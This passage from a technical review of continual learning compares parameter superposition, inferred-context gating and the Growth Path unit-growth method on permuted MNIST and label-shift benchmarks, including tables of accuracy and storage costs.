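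To test changes in the inputs, Cheung and colleagues trained networks on 50 permutations of MNIST, with 1,000 batches for each. After training, accuracy on the last ten permutations averaged 97.6% with binary keys and 61.8% for an ordinary network. They quote 97.0% for elastic weight consolidation from an earlier paper. With 2,048 units per hidden layer, accuracy on the first permutation was almost unchanged after training on the other 49.

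To test changes in the outputs, they trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and then on four sets of ten classes from CIFAR-100, using the same ten outputs throughout. The network with keys kept almost all of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network forgot much more, even with a separate output layer for each task. But each set brought new photographs, so the experiment didn't test relabelling the same images.

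Superposition should be able to handle a label swap, because the key supplies the missing context. The same image of a zero, multiplied by a different key, reaches the shared weights as a different input. But the learner has to know which key to use, and after an unannounced swap it would keep using the old key and overwrite the old model. Cheung and colleagues leave choosing keys automatically to future work. When a task returns, a learner could try each stored key on the latest labelled images.

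A new key also slows recovery. If every layer gets one, this scrambles the features the network has already learned, and it has to learn almost from scratch. For a label swap, changing only the last layer's key would leave the features usable.

### Gates that infer the current task

Some systems infer the context from the stream. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games, a separate module inferred which game was being played. Supplying the game's true identity instead improved the total score only modestly. The games look different, so they could be identified from the inputs alone, as with transposed digits.

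To handle conflicting labels, He and colleagues infer the current context from the last *k* labelled examples. In one version, a few gradient steps on these examples set a mask that strengthens or weakens the shared weights, and the network predicts with the masked weights. Another rule protects the shared weights by changing the more certain ones more slowly. He and colleagues report that this combination learned sequences of tasks that the protection rule could not without inferred context. They aim to recover an old skill quickly when it is needed, so they accept some loss in the meantime. Just after a switch, most of the *k* examples still come from the old context, so a large *k* delays the network's response.

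Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, found that gradient descent can learn the contexts as well. Their network has several parallel weight matrices, or paths, each multiplied by a gate $c^p$:

$$y = \sum_p c^p\, W^p x$$

Gradient descent updates both the gates and the weights. The gates learn faster, and extra loss terms keep them positive and their sum close to 1. The network receives no information about which task is current or when the task changes.

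In simulations with two alternating tasks, the network at first relearned each task in every block by changing its weights. Each path gradually specialised in one task, and the network then switched tasks mainly by changing its gates. These switches became faster with practice. A version without the fast, bounded gates kept relearning the tasks and became slower.

A simplified form of the equations explains the speed-up. Two numbers $w^p$ describe how much of each task's rule path *p* contains. Apart from the terms that bound the gates, each gate changes at the rate

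$$\tau_c\,\frac{dc^p}{dt} = w^p\cdot(y^*-y)$$

where $\tau_c$ is the time scale of the gates, $y^*$ the correct output and *y* the network's output, both expressed in the same two numbers. Suppose path 1 contains only task 1, (1, 0), path 2 only task 2, (0, 1), and the first gate is open. When task 2 begins, $y^*-y$ is (−1, 1). The product is −1 for path 1 and +1 for path 2, so the first gate closes as the second opens. If the two paths had learned the same mixture, the products would be equal and nothing would separate the gates.

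Fast gates also protect what the paths have learned. Let $\bar w$ measure how specialised the paths are, with 1 meaning completely, and let $\bar c$ be the difference between the gates, which goes from 1 to −1 during a switch. If $\tau_w$ is the time scale of the weights, then

$$\bar w = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\tau_c}{2\tau_w}\left(1-\bar c^{\,2}\right)}$$

In the main simulation the gates were about 43 times faster than the weights, so specialisation would fall only to 0.994 halfway through a switch, compared with 0.71 if the gates and weights were equally fast. The formula leaves out the damage done when both paths drift towards the current task.

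Sandbrink and colleagues also tested a true label shift. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST to about 90% accuracy and attached gated paths to its last hidden layer. One task used the usual labels. The other moved the even digits to the first five outputs and the odd digits to the last five, which changed eight of the ten labels. A fixed mapping from images to labels could average at most 60% accuracy across the two tasks. After the first few switches between tasks, the gated network regained its accuracy quickly, while the comparison network had to relearn the labels each time. The paper plots accuracy over ten random seeds but doesn't give recovery times.

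The speed-up applies only to tasks that return. When a labelling first appears, some path has to learn it, and a network with too few paths may have to overwrite one. With the same total training time, the paths specialised more when blocks were longer, so very frequent switches could prevent them from specialising.

### The Growth Path on permuted and returning tasks

Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, let the network change which units it has. Like the unit resets of continual backpropagation, their method removes little-used units, but the size of the network can change. Every 100 updates, each layer receives the same fixed budget of "nutrient", passed down from the outputs. A unit *j* passes its supply $\sigma_j$ to the units below it according to how much it uses them, so unit *i* receives

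$$n_i = \sum_j \sigma_j\,\frac{\bar a_i\,|W_{ij}|}{\sum_k \bar a_k\,|W_{kj}|}$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the unit's average activity and $W_{ij}$ its weight to unit *j*. Units with a high running average of nutrient divide, and units with a low one die. The rule uses neither labels nor the loss, and it needs no signal when the task changes.

With the Adam optimizer, the Growth Path's online accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.2% over 800 permutations of MNIST. An ordinary network of the same starting size fell from 93.1% to 88.6%, and the better of two networks matched to sizes the Growth Path reached fell from 94.2% to 91.1%. With plain gradient descent (SGD), the Growth Path started 2.1 points behind the larger ordinary network, caught up after about 200 permutations and finished 2.3 points ahead. Old knowledge is useless in this stream, so the result shows lasting plasticity but does not measure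 retention.

A second stream had 2,000 tasks of 24,000 images each. Digits, letters and Japanese characters kept returning, but every task assigned the ten classes to new outputs, so each change was a label shift. The Growth Path was 0.8 to 1.6 points more accurate than ordinary networks of matched size when trained with Adam, but about as accurate or slightly less accurate when trained with SGD.

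On the same stream, the network forgot more with the Growth Path and Adam than the ordinary network did. For 200 tasks, the pixels of every image were rearranged by the same fixed permutation. During this period, accuracy on the familiar images fell by 1.9 to 2.4 points with the Growth Path and Adam, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 points in the ordinary network. Recovery took 62 to 75 tasks, or about 1.5 to 1.8 million images.

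To protect rarely used knowledge, Jin and Li also tried making starved units dormant instead of deleting them. A dormant unit keeps its weights and wakes when the units above it would use it enough. They tested this on a trained network that saw Japanese characters in only one task out of 20. With Adam, each of those tasks woke 122 to 151 units, while each task with common images woke 3 to 8, so the context could be inferred from the network's activity.

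The next table gives late accuracy in per cent. Each task again had new labels, so the scores reflect how well the network preserved its features and how fast it learned the new labels.

| Network | Common images | Rare characters | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Adam | 93.9 | 72.4 | 100% |
| Growth Path with dormancy, Adam | 95.1 | 80.5 | 71% |
| Ordinary, SGD | 96.1 | 87.8 | 100% |
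| Growth Path with dormancy, SGD | 96.5 | 87.5 | 85% |

Dormancy recovered about half of what Adam had lost on the rare characters, while switching from Adam to SGD recovered all of it without any new method. The experiments used five seeds and compared the Growth Path only with ordinary networks and its own variants, not with continual backpropagation or replay.

### What each method needs

The table shows what the methods would need in the small network from earlier, with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units, 10 outputs and 79,400 weights.

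| Method | Must know when the task changes? | Stores examples? | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | No, but must detect label shifts to correct its memory | Yes | 785,000 numbers for 1,000 images |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Yes | Only to calculate importances | 158,800 numbers |
| Learning without forgetting | Yes | No | 79,400 numbers |
| Utility-based perturbed gradient descent | No | No | 79,400 numbers |
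| Parameter superposition, binary keys | Yes, and which task it is | No | 884 signs per task |
| Context from recent examples | No | The last *k* | 785 numbers per example, plus the mask |
| Gated paths in the last layer | No | No | 1,000 weights and a gate per extra path |
| Growth Path | No | No | 300 numbers, plus new or dormant units |

Storing a separate output layer for each set of conflicting labels takes little memory. Ten output layers have 10,000 weights in total, about 6% of what elastic weight consolidation adds. But a stored output layer works only with the features it was trained on, so the hidden layer would have to stay nearly fixed while the labels change.
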